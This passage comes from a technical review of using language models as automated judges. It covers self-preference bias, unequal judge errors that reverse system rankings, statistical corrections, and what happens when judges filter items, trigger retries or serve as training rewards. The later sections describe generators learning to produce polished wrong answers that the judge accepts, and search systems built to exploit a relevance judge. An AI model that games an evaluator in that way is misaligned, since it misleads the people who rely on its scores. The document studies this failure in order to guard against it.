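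A change in the form of the output can have the same effect. Crayton's scorer applied fixed rules to most responses and sent unclear ones to a language model. With such a scorer, a new prompt can change the overall error rate by producing more unclear responses, even if the rules and the model each err at the same rate as before. In safety evaluation, *A Coin Flip for Safety* used 6,642 human-verified labels to show that judges' performance often falls to near chance when the style and conditions of the outputs shift.

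### Judges and their own provider's models

The most studied source of unequal errors is a judge's preference for its own answers or those of related models. This preference is hard to measure because those answers may actually be better.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that a simple measure of a judge's bias toward its own model family can mislead because it also reflects answer quality. The study used four families of open models from 2024 (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families to 194 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders. The simple measure compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. By that measure, Qwen was biased by 16 points and Yi not at all. But Qwen had the strongest answers and Yi the weakest, and across the four families the measure had a correlation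 of 0.95 with answer quality.

A better measure keeps the answers fixed and changes the judge. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% on average from the other three. By this measure, all four judges favoured their own family, by an average of 6.7 points, ranging from 3.4 for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. For comparison, the median gap between adjacent chatbots in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public ranking, was 1.1 points.

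Differences in quality don't seem to explain why judges prefer text from their own model family. On 248 pairs where two human annotators agreed on a verdict, adjusting for that verdict barely changed the estimated preference. Familiarity may explain much of it. Their own family's text was easier for judges to predict, and adjusting for this reduced the estimate by 61%, though this correlation doesn't establish the cause. The true preference could also be larger than measured, because the study counted a pair as a tie when swapping the order of the answers changed the judge's choice, which happened in 55% of cases.

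Other studies find the same tendency in different settings. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions, and on average each placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Even the judges with the weakest answers did this. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that a GPT-4 judge favoured models from its own provider in real leaderboard data, and notes that collecting more comparisons the same way doesn't remove this bias. Afrasyab found that GPT-5.5 ranked second of four models when it was the only judge, but third when a panel of four judges did the ranking, and it stayed third whichever judge was left out.

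Giving the judge a detailed list of criteria doesn't reliably prevent the problem. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a ratio that is above 1 when a judge over-credits related models more than others. The ratio was 11.9 for GPT-5 on programming problems. Most ratios were much closer to 1, and Llama 4 Maverick's was 0.72 on medical conversations, meaning it over-credited related models less than others.

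Some of the self-preference may come from labels that show who produced an answer. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models make selections instead of writing text, so that style couldn't reveal the author. When judges didn't know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared and even reversed slightly. Telling a judge that a selection was its own raised the score, whether or not that was true. Hiding authorship is therefore worth doing, but it may not be enough for written answers. In the medical study, knowing which model had written an answer did not explain the bias.

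### A reversal on biology questions

Fiedler studied what unequal errors do to a comparison, first in simulations and then with real judges. In the simulations one system was truly five points better, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity were equal for any given system. The judged rate is then

$$p = \tfrac{1}{2} + J\left(\theta - \tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

so a judge that is better at judging one system pushes that system's rate further from one half. To illustrate, suppose the true rates are 0.70 and 0.75 and the judge's $J$ is 0.3 on the first system and 0.6 on the second. The judged rates are 0.56 and 0.65, a gap of nine points instead of five.

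If a researcher corrects the gap using a calibration sample from the first system only, dividing 0.09 by 0.3 gives 0.30, six times the true gap. In Fiedler's simulations, with $J$ at 0.3 for one system and 0.6 for the other, the Rogan–Gladen correction with a shared calibration sample was also further from the truth than the uncorrected gap. Its 95% intervals missed the true gap too often at moderate values of $J$, even when the two systems' values differed by only 0.05. The intervals from PPI++ with separate labels for each system contained the true gap close to 95% of the time throughout.

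The real data came from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Two fairly small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions and wrote out their reasoning. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B judged whether the reasoning led to the correct answer, without seeing the final letter. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. The shared calibration sample contained only Qwen's answers, as if Qwen were an established system and Gemma 3 a new one whose answers nobody had labelled.

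The table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's.

| Estimate | Biology, Mistral Large | Biology, Gemma 4 | Mathematics, Mistral Large | Mathematics, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.048 | +0.048 | +0.003 | +0.003 |
| Judged difference | −0.127 | −0.115 | −0.046 | −0.038 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −0.330 | −0.218 | −0.089 | −0.057 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.002 | −0.066 | −0.037 | −0.008 |
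| PPI++, separate calibration | +0.149 | +0.137 | −0.009 | −0.008 |

In biology, both judges put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction roughly doubled or tripled the error. In mathematics, the two models were nearly tied, but the judges gave Qwen a clear lead. Every interval for the judged differences excluded zero, with or without the shared correction, so a researcher would have reported each of these wrong results as statistically significant.

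The biology reversal came mainly from unequal sensitivity. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's, and this gap alone lowers Gemma 3's judged rate by about 19 points. Mistral Large's false-accept rates were similar, at 60% for Qwen and 65% for Gemma 3. The shared correction divided the judged difference of −0.127 by 0.38, the $J$ measured on Qwen, which gives −0.33.

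Separate calibration removed the false certainty, but other problems remained. Mistral Large's $J$ on Gemma 3's biology answers was only 0.09, so the Rogan–Gladen interval ran from −0.64 to +0.53. PPI++ got the direction of the difference right, but its estimate was about three times too large. The calibration sample probably caused this error. PPI++ relies mostly on the labels when the judge is weak, and judging by the widths of the published intervals, Gemma 3 was right on about 81% of the calibration questions and Qwen on about 68%.

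This study checks the judges against an answer key, not human raters. A person might also reject an argument that reached the right letter through bad reasoning, so some of the "false rejections" of Gemma 3's answers may have been reasonable. The study shows that unequal errors can reverse the comparison given by the key, but it doesn't show that these judges would have disagreed with people as much as they did with the key. The own-provider preference is also absent here, since Gemma 4 understated the accuracy of its predecessor, Gemma 3, and overstated Qwen's.

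### Comparing J between systems

Fiedler proposes using the difference in $J$ between two systems as a warning sign. In biology, the difference was about 0.3 for both judges and its interval clearly excluded zero, so this check would have caught the worst failures. But measuring the difference requires labels for both systems, so the check would also have undone much of the reduction in labeling from sharing a calibration sample.

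A small difference in $J$ is less informative. For the mathematics questions, the intervals for both judges included zero, yet the shared correction still turned a tie into a lead for Qwen. Reusing one system's error rates for system 1 shifts its corrected rate by

$$\frac{\theta_1\,\Delta s + (1-\theta_1)\,\Delta f}{J},$$

where $\Delta s$ and $\Delta f$ are system 1's error rates minus those of the calibration system, and $J$ is the calibration system's. For Mistral Large, this accounts for about five of the seven points by which the corrected figure for Gemma 3 was too low. Switching to PPI++ doesn't avoid the problem if the calibration sample is still shared because, as Fiedler proves, it is then unbiased only with Rogan–Gladen's weight of $1/J$.

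Two systems can also come out in the wrong order when $J$ is the same for both. Suppose the judge has its usual sensitivity of 0.95 and false-accept rate of 0.40 on the weaker system, but is stricter with the better one, at 0.83 and 0.28. $J$ is 0.55 for both, but the judged rate is 0.61 for the better system and 0.62 for the weaker one. When a judge is more lenient toward one system, its sensitivity and false-accept rate both rise on that system, so $J$, the difference between them, can stay the same.

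Fiedler's engineering questions come close to this case. The interval for Mistral Large's difference in $J$ included zero, but the judge accepted 36% of Gemma 3's wrong answers and 20% of Qwen's, a gap that chance doesn't easily explain. The difference in $J$ is only a summary, so it doesn't replace separate comparisons of the two error rates.

A correct judged gap doesn't prove that the judge has equal error rates on both systems either. On law questions, Mistral Large judged Gemma 3 to be ahead by 2.5 points when the true lead was 2.6. But its $J$ was below 0.2 for both models, and it greatly overstated the accuracy of both, by amounts that happened to be almost the same.

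### Gaps that come out too wide

On the engineering questions, Mistral Large judged Gemma 3 to be 9.3 points better than Qwen, when the true difference was 1.2. Equal error rates on the two systems can't produce this, because they can only shrink a gap. The judged gap is wider than the true one whenever the judge's excess is larger for the better system. In the running example, if the judge accepted only 10% of the weaker system's invalid items, that system's judged rate would be 0.44 and the gap would be 0.29 instead of 0.20.

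In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, the human rater's average usefulness score rose from 3.00 out of 5 for the raw code to 4.25 for the tidied code, while the judge's rose from 1.30 to 4.75. The judge's gap was 2.8 times the human's, mostly because the judge scored the raw code much lower than the human did.

The judge's wider use of the scale can't be the whole explanation. The judge's gap was 1.1 times the human's for the usefulness of comments, but more than twice the human's for the clarity of the code's structure. The human evidence is weak because it comes from one volunteer with no experience of this kind of code, who gave repeated pairs the same score only a quarter of the time. The judge and the model that tidied the code also came from the same company, so a preference for its own provider's output may have contributed.

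A larger study, *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), suggests the same thing but isn't conclusive. In it, 162 people used GPT or Claude models to create an image, write a job application message and invent funny acronyms. GPT-5 scored the results from 1 to 5, and three people per task scored a sample of them without knowing which model had helped.

| Model family | GPT-5's average | Human average | Difference |
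|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 3.85 | 3.52 | +0.33 |
| Claude | 3.56 | 3.40 | +0.15 |

GPT-5 rated both families higher than the human raters did, by 0.33 for its own family and 0.15 for the other. The difference between these gaps could be due to chance (p = 0.07). If the difference is real, more than half of the GPT family's 0.29-point lead comes from the judge, since human raters gave it a lead of only 0.12.

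Morabito and colleagues mainly studied whether the way a model is presented still shapes people's impressions of it after they have used it, and weren't trying to rank the two families. They also used GPT-5's scores to test whether people produce better work when they believe they are using a stronger model. Each group in that comparison included both families equally, so any bias GPT-5 had toward GPT models would largely cancel out. The design gives less protection to the finding that stronger models led to better work, because GPT-5 was also the strongest GPT model in the study. If it scored its own outputs more generously than those of other GPT models, adjusting for family wouldn't remove that bias.

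### What a comparison needs

Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating every combination of judge and model. This requires human labels for each system, preferably on the same tasks, so that differences in task difficulty aren't mistaken for differences in the judge's errors. The raters shouldn't know which system produced an item.

With paired labels, a researcher can check the comparison directly. Crayton compared 300 pairs of responses in which the same model answered the same question about something invented, once under a prompt that expressed certainty and once under a neutral one. The automatic scorer found 9.3 points more unsupported claims under the first prompt. The reference rater, itself a language model, found 2.3 points more, with an interval that included zero. The scorer therefore overstated the gap by 7.0 points (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8). In a separate audit, its F1 score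 over all prompts had been 0.916, which most readers would take as a sign that it was reliable.

Two other comparisons in the same audit kept their direction. One shrank from 11.3 points to 7.0, and the other barely changed from about −16. Crayton also tried correcting the 11.3-point gap with only 48 labels per prompt from a different sample. The corrected gap was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7, so the paired labels were far more useful.

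If paired labels aren't available for all the items, the next best check is to ask how unequal the errors would have to be to explain the whole judged gap. Suppose two systems are really equal, with a human-rated rate of $\theta$. The judged gap is then

$$p_1-p_2 = (1-\theta)(f_1-f_2) + \theta(s_1-s_2).$$

If the sensitivities are equal, judge error alone can produce a judged gap of $d$ only if the false-accept rates differ by $d/(1-\theta)$. For judged rates of 0.73 and 0.62, with $\theta$ at 0.60, the required difference is 0.11/0.40, or about 0.28. The conclusion that system 1 is better therefore stands as long as the judge's false-accept rate is less than about 28 points higher for system 1 than for system 2. For the misleading result of 0.74 against 0.73, a difference of 2.5 points would be enough, so that result does not support a conclusion.

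This limit should be compared with the interval for the measured difference in false-accept rates. Suppose people label 200 items from each system, and the judge falsely accepts 32 of 80 rejected items from the first and 48 of 120 from the second. Both rates are 0.40, and the 95% interval for the difference is about ±0.14, well within the limit of 0.28. The order would hold even if sensitivity also differed by as much as its own interval allows. With a judged gap of five points, the limit would be 0.125, and the same labels would not be enough to establish the order. With only 50 labels per system, the interval would widen to ±0.28, and even the 11-point gap would be in doubt.

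Using a judge from a provider that has no system in the comparison removes one likely cause of unequal errors. Using a panel and leaving out the judge from each system's own provider is less satisfactory, because each system is then scored by a different set of judges, some stricter than others.

The human labels needed to test whether the judge errs equally on both systems can also be used to compare the systems directly, without any assumption about the judge. In the example with 200 labels per system, people accepted 60% of one system's items and 40% of the other's, a gap of 20 points with a margin of error of about ten points. Adding the judge's verdicts on another 1,000 items from each system, using PPI++ with separate calibration for each system, would reduce the margin to about eight points.

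## When the judge also selects or shapes the items

So far the judge has only measured items it had no part in producing. Many researchers also use the judge to filter items, keeping only those it accepts, or to provide the reward when training a generator to produce items it will accept. Both uses change what the judged rate means and can make an earlier calibration sample misleading.

### Filtering and precision

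Suppose a researcher generates 1,000 candidate items, keeps the 730 that the judge in the running example accepts, and publishes them as a dataset. The dataset's judged rate is 100% by construction. That is still an upper bound on the human-rated rate, but only because no rate can exceed 100%, and it would be the same for any judge and any candidates. The number that matters now is the judge's precision, the share of kept items that humans would accept:

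$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\theta}{s\theta + f(1-\theta)}.$$

The filter multiplies the ratio of valid to invalid items by $s/f$, about 2.4 here, whatever the starting ratio. If very few candidates are valid, most of the items that pass the filter will therefore still be invalid.

| Valid share of candidates | Share the judge keeps | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
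| 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A researcher might measure a precision of 0.78 on an easy topic and then use the judge to filter candidates on a hard one, where only 20% are valid. Nearly two thirds of the accepted items on the hard topic would be invalid. A stricter cutoff is more useful here than it was for measuring a rate. If the judge accepts only items it scores 5 out of 5, its sensitivity is 0.60 and its false-accept rate is 0.05, and precision on the hard topic rises to 0.75. The judge then keeps just 16% of the candidates, which may not matter if candidates are easy to generate.

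None of the earlier corrections can recover the human-rated rate from verdicts on the filtered dataset. A consistent judge accepts every item in it, valid or not, so its $J$ there is 0.

### What a filter removes

A filter also discards valid items, and those may differ from the ones it keeps. Tang and Qu measured this on their grammar benchmarks. Their panel of models missed most of the English pairs whose labels people did not support, and each model on its own caught between 9% and 20% of them. When the models rated each sentence separately instead of choosing the better one, they caught between 38% and 52%, similar to one human judge, but they also objected to many pairs that people clearly supported.

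Tang and Qu next removed every English and French pair that one of these rating judges, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had flagged, and tested ten open language models on the rest. The models' accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points. Removing the same number of pairs at random made no difference.

Some of that rise is legitimate, since models do badly on pairs with doubtful labels. But among the pairs that people supported, the models scored 18.9 points lower on those the filter rejected than on those it accepted. The filter was removing pairs that people get right and models get wrong, the ones a benchmark most needs. The models also scored 13.7 points lower on pairs that a single human judge objected to. Tang and Qu suggest that the judge and the tested models share preferences because they learned from similar text, though their data don't test that explanation.

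On the French benchmark, the filter removed 426 of 1,693 pairs, including 341 whose labels people had supported. It kept 27 of the 112 pairs whose labels lacked support. Precision, the share of pairs with supported labels, rose from 93% to 98%, but every model scored higher on this version than on a version filtered by people, by 3.4 points on average. The two versions of the English benchmark gave the same average accuracy, perhaps because the filter removed only 31 pairs. The ranking of the ten models hardly changed under any filter, so the filtering mainly distorted their absolute scores.

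A filter can also select for something its user didn't intend. In *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026), four models wrote 10,794 misleading stories about recent events, and GPT-4o-mini kept the 8,201 that it thought an average reader would believe and share. Two people who didn't know its verdicts then rated 180 of the stories for trustworthiness on a five-point scale. The accepted stories averaged 3.24 and the rejected ones 2.95. The difference is probably real (p = 0.038), but it corresponds to an AUC of 0.59, about the same as judge B, the poor ranker. The comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-4o-mini, because most of its rejections were for stories it thought people wouldn't share, and the raters scored only trustworthiness. The two raters also often disagreed.

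The larger problem was that none of the 150 accepted stories that annotators checked was verifiably false. They found 114 true, 28 unverifiable and 8 misleading. The judge's instructions were about believability, and true stories are believable. The judge also accepted news-style writing more often. With topic and event held fixed, it accepted 90% of third-person reports but 45% of texts that told the reader to do something. Kanaan and colleagues later wrote false notices that asked readers to act, and the judge accepted only one of the 800 about consumer finance and disaster relief. They kept notices on those subjects regardless of the judge's verdicts.

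### Retrying until the judge accepts

Many AI systems try again when a judge rejects their work. If a generator cannot solve a task, the judge in the example still accepts each attempt with probability 0.40. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of ten attempts is $1 - 0.6^{10}$, or 0.99.

Suppose the 200 items in the running example were first attempts at 200 tasks. The generator always solves 120 of these tasks and never solves the other 80. The judge rejects 54 attempts, and the generator retries those tasks. It can solve only six of them.

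| Attempt | Valid answers accepted | Invalid answers accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 114 | 32 | 0.78 |
| Second | 5.7 | 19.2 | 0.23 |
| Third | 0.3 | 11.5 | 0.02 |

After ten attempts, the judge has accepted an answer to nearly all 200 tasks, while humans would still accept answers to only 120. The gap between their acceptance rates has grown from 13 percentage points to almost 40, although the judge's error rates on any single attempt have not changed. A calibration sample of first attempts would not reveal this increase.

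*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found the same pattern when human-written software tests judged the answers. Easy tasks drop out after a few attempts, and wrong answers are more likely to pass on the hard tasks that remain. If a wrong answer is harmful enough, it is best not to attempt the task at all.

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) checked late acceptances directly. They grouped mathematics problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic verifier accepted one. Human experts and two language models then re-checked a sample of the accepted solutions.

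| Attempts needed | Wrong, according to experts | Wrong, according to DS-R1-Qwen-32B | Wrong, according to Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 12% | 7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18% | 10% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24% | 13% |

Both models' labels showed the upward trend, but each model flagged at most about half as many errors as the experts did, so a second judge would have been a poor substitute for human labels.

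The 0.99 figure is too high when errors aren't independent. Iyengar (2026) reports in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fooled at least six of eight judges. Whether a judge accepts a wrong answer evidently depends a lot on the answer. Suppose the example's judge accepts 70% of wrong answers on half of the unsolvable tasks and 10% on the other half. Its false-accept rate is still 0.40, but the chance of at least one acceptance in ten attempts falls to 0.83. If the generator gives the same wrong answer every time and the judge is consistent, retrying doesn't raise the chance above 0.40.

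Retrying has a limit even on tasks that the generator can sometimes solve. If a system makes $N$ attempts at a task and submits one of the accepted answers at random, Iyengar's formula for the chance that the submitted answer is valid is

$$\text{precision} \times \left[1-(1-p)^N\right],$$

where $p$ is the chance that the judge accepts any one attempt. For a task that the generator solves 20% of the time, ten attempts include a valid one with probability 0.89. The judge almost certainly accepts something, but the submitted answer is valid with probability only 0.37. More attempts can't raise that figure, because it has reached the judge's precision on this task.

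Submitting the answer with the highest score may do better, but a calibration sample pooled over many tasks can exaggerate how well a judge picks the best answer to a given task. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports that GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores over 5,000 prompts, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement was about which prompts tended to get good answers. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest out of four gave 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have given over a random choice. Frequent ties were part of the problem, and asking the judge to compare two answers directly helped considerably.

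### Training against the judge

Training a generator on the judge's verdicts changes the kinds of invalid items the generator produces. Suppose 30 of the 80 invalid items in the running example are polished, and the judge accepts 27 of them. The other 50 are obviously wrong, and the judge accepts 5. The overall false-accept rate is still 32/80, or 0.40.

A researcher now trains a generator to imitate the 146 accepted items, and it reproduces their mix. The training helps, raising the human-rated validity rate from 0.60 to 0.78. But 27 in every 32 invalid items are now polished, and the judge's false-accept rate has also risen, to about 0.78. The judge accepts 91% of the new items.

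Using the old calibration sample here would be misleading. A judged rate of 0.91 is above the old break-even rate of 0.89, so it would appear to be a lower bound on the human-rated rate. The Rogan–Gladen correction would raise it to 0.93, which is 15 points too high.

The judged rate can also rise when the generator gets no more items right. If the generator still gets 60% of items right but learns to polish all its failures, the judge accepts 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.40, or 93%. The judged rate has then risen by 20 points, and it is 33 points above the human-rated rate instead of 13. The break-even rate has also risen, to 0.95, so the judged rate is an upper bound on the human-rated rate for a wider range of systems than before.

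There is some evidence that false-accept rates rise as generators improve. Iyengar found on three programming benchmarks that wrong answers from more capable models were more likely to pass. For verifiers that give scores, this happened because the cutoff no longer suited the stronger model. A researcher could reset the cutoff using new labels.

Rao and colleagues also report suggestive results from training Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of accepted and rejected solutions. Increasing the number of attempts per problem from 2 to 16 tripled the number of training pairs, but the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 21.7 to 20.7. They blame the drop on solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. They also argue that solutions a model rarely produces are harder to learn from even when correct, so the verifier's errors may not be the only cause.

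### The dispute over search evaluation

Researchers who evaluate search engines disagree about whether an LLM judge can stay useful once developers build systems around it. At TREC, a long-running series of evaluations organised by the US standards agency NIST, human assessors decide which passages are relevant to a query. Systems score well if they rank relevant passages near the top of their results.

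Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, compared human assessors with a judge called UMBRELA on systems submitted that year. The judge was more lenient, but its ranking of the systems had a Kendall correlation of 0.89 with the assessors' ranking, so only about 5% or 6% of pairs were in a different order. Having people work with the judge brought no clear gain. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that the judge could replace fully manual assessment for measuring how well systems perform.

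Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reply that a judge of relevance is a ranking method, so developers can put it inside their systems. One team had already submitted a system built to exploit this kind of judge, and it ranked 5th by the judge's labels and 28th by the assessors'. Clarke and Dietz then simulated every system using UMBRELA's labels to reorder its results. Among the top 60 systems, the correlation between the judge's and the assessors' rankings fell from 0.84 to 0.63. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 by the judge's labels but 0.68 to 0.72 by the assessors'.

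Reordering the results also improved the systems as measured by human judgments, so developers have a legitimate reason to do it. Clarke and Dietz cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target, and predict that the agreement seen in 2024 will decline as developers adopt such judges.

Their simulation is an extreme case, because each system used exactly the labels that later scored it. But the bias can also appear when systems don't use those labels. In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) turned eight ranking models into judges and found that the models rated their own rankings highest, followed by those of models from the same family.

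Defenders of such judgments point to rankings of real systems and to the limits of human assessment. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of search in Brazilian Portuguese, found a judge too generous on individual documents but suitable for comparing systems on two measures that reward placing relevant documents early. It was unsuitable for comparing them on precision or recall in the top ten. Because human annotators also differ, the study suggests that a judge may be a stable baseline when a project can afford only one human annotator. Even *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) accepts that human labels underrate a system that is better than the people who made them, though it argues against LLM labels because a system cannot score better than the model that made them.

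These replies support using a judge to rank systems that don't contain it. They don't answer the prediction about later systems, because a high correlation in 2024 is evidence only about systems that existed then. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) takes the middle position that judges should help researchers make better use of scarce assessor time instead of replacing assessors.

### Labelling the final items

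The remedy in all these cases is to have people rate a new random sample of the final items, drawn after the filtering, retrying or training has finished. This is straightforward for a filtered dataset. If people accept 156 of 200 sampled items, the estimated validity rate is 0.78, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.06, and the estimate requires no assumption about the judge.

When a system retries, the sample should be a sample of tasks. People rate the answer the system finally submitted, and a task with no accepted answer counts as a failure. Labelling extra answers that needed many attempts is also worthwhile, as long as the estimate weights them by their true share.

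After training, the judge still rejects some items, so the earlier corrections work again if developers calibrate them on the new sample instead of the old one. Each further round of training requires another sample, because the false-accept rate may have changed again. Developers should also keep these labels out of the training data, or the generator may start to fit the labelled items too.

A sample of the final items can't show which valid items a filter removed. Tang and Qu therefore recommend sending pairs that a model rejects to human judges instead of deleting them. On the French benchmark, people would have had to check 426 pairs, a quarter of the total, and could have kept 341 of them.
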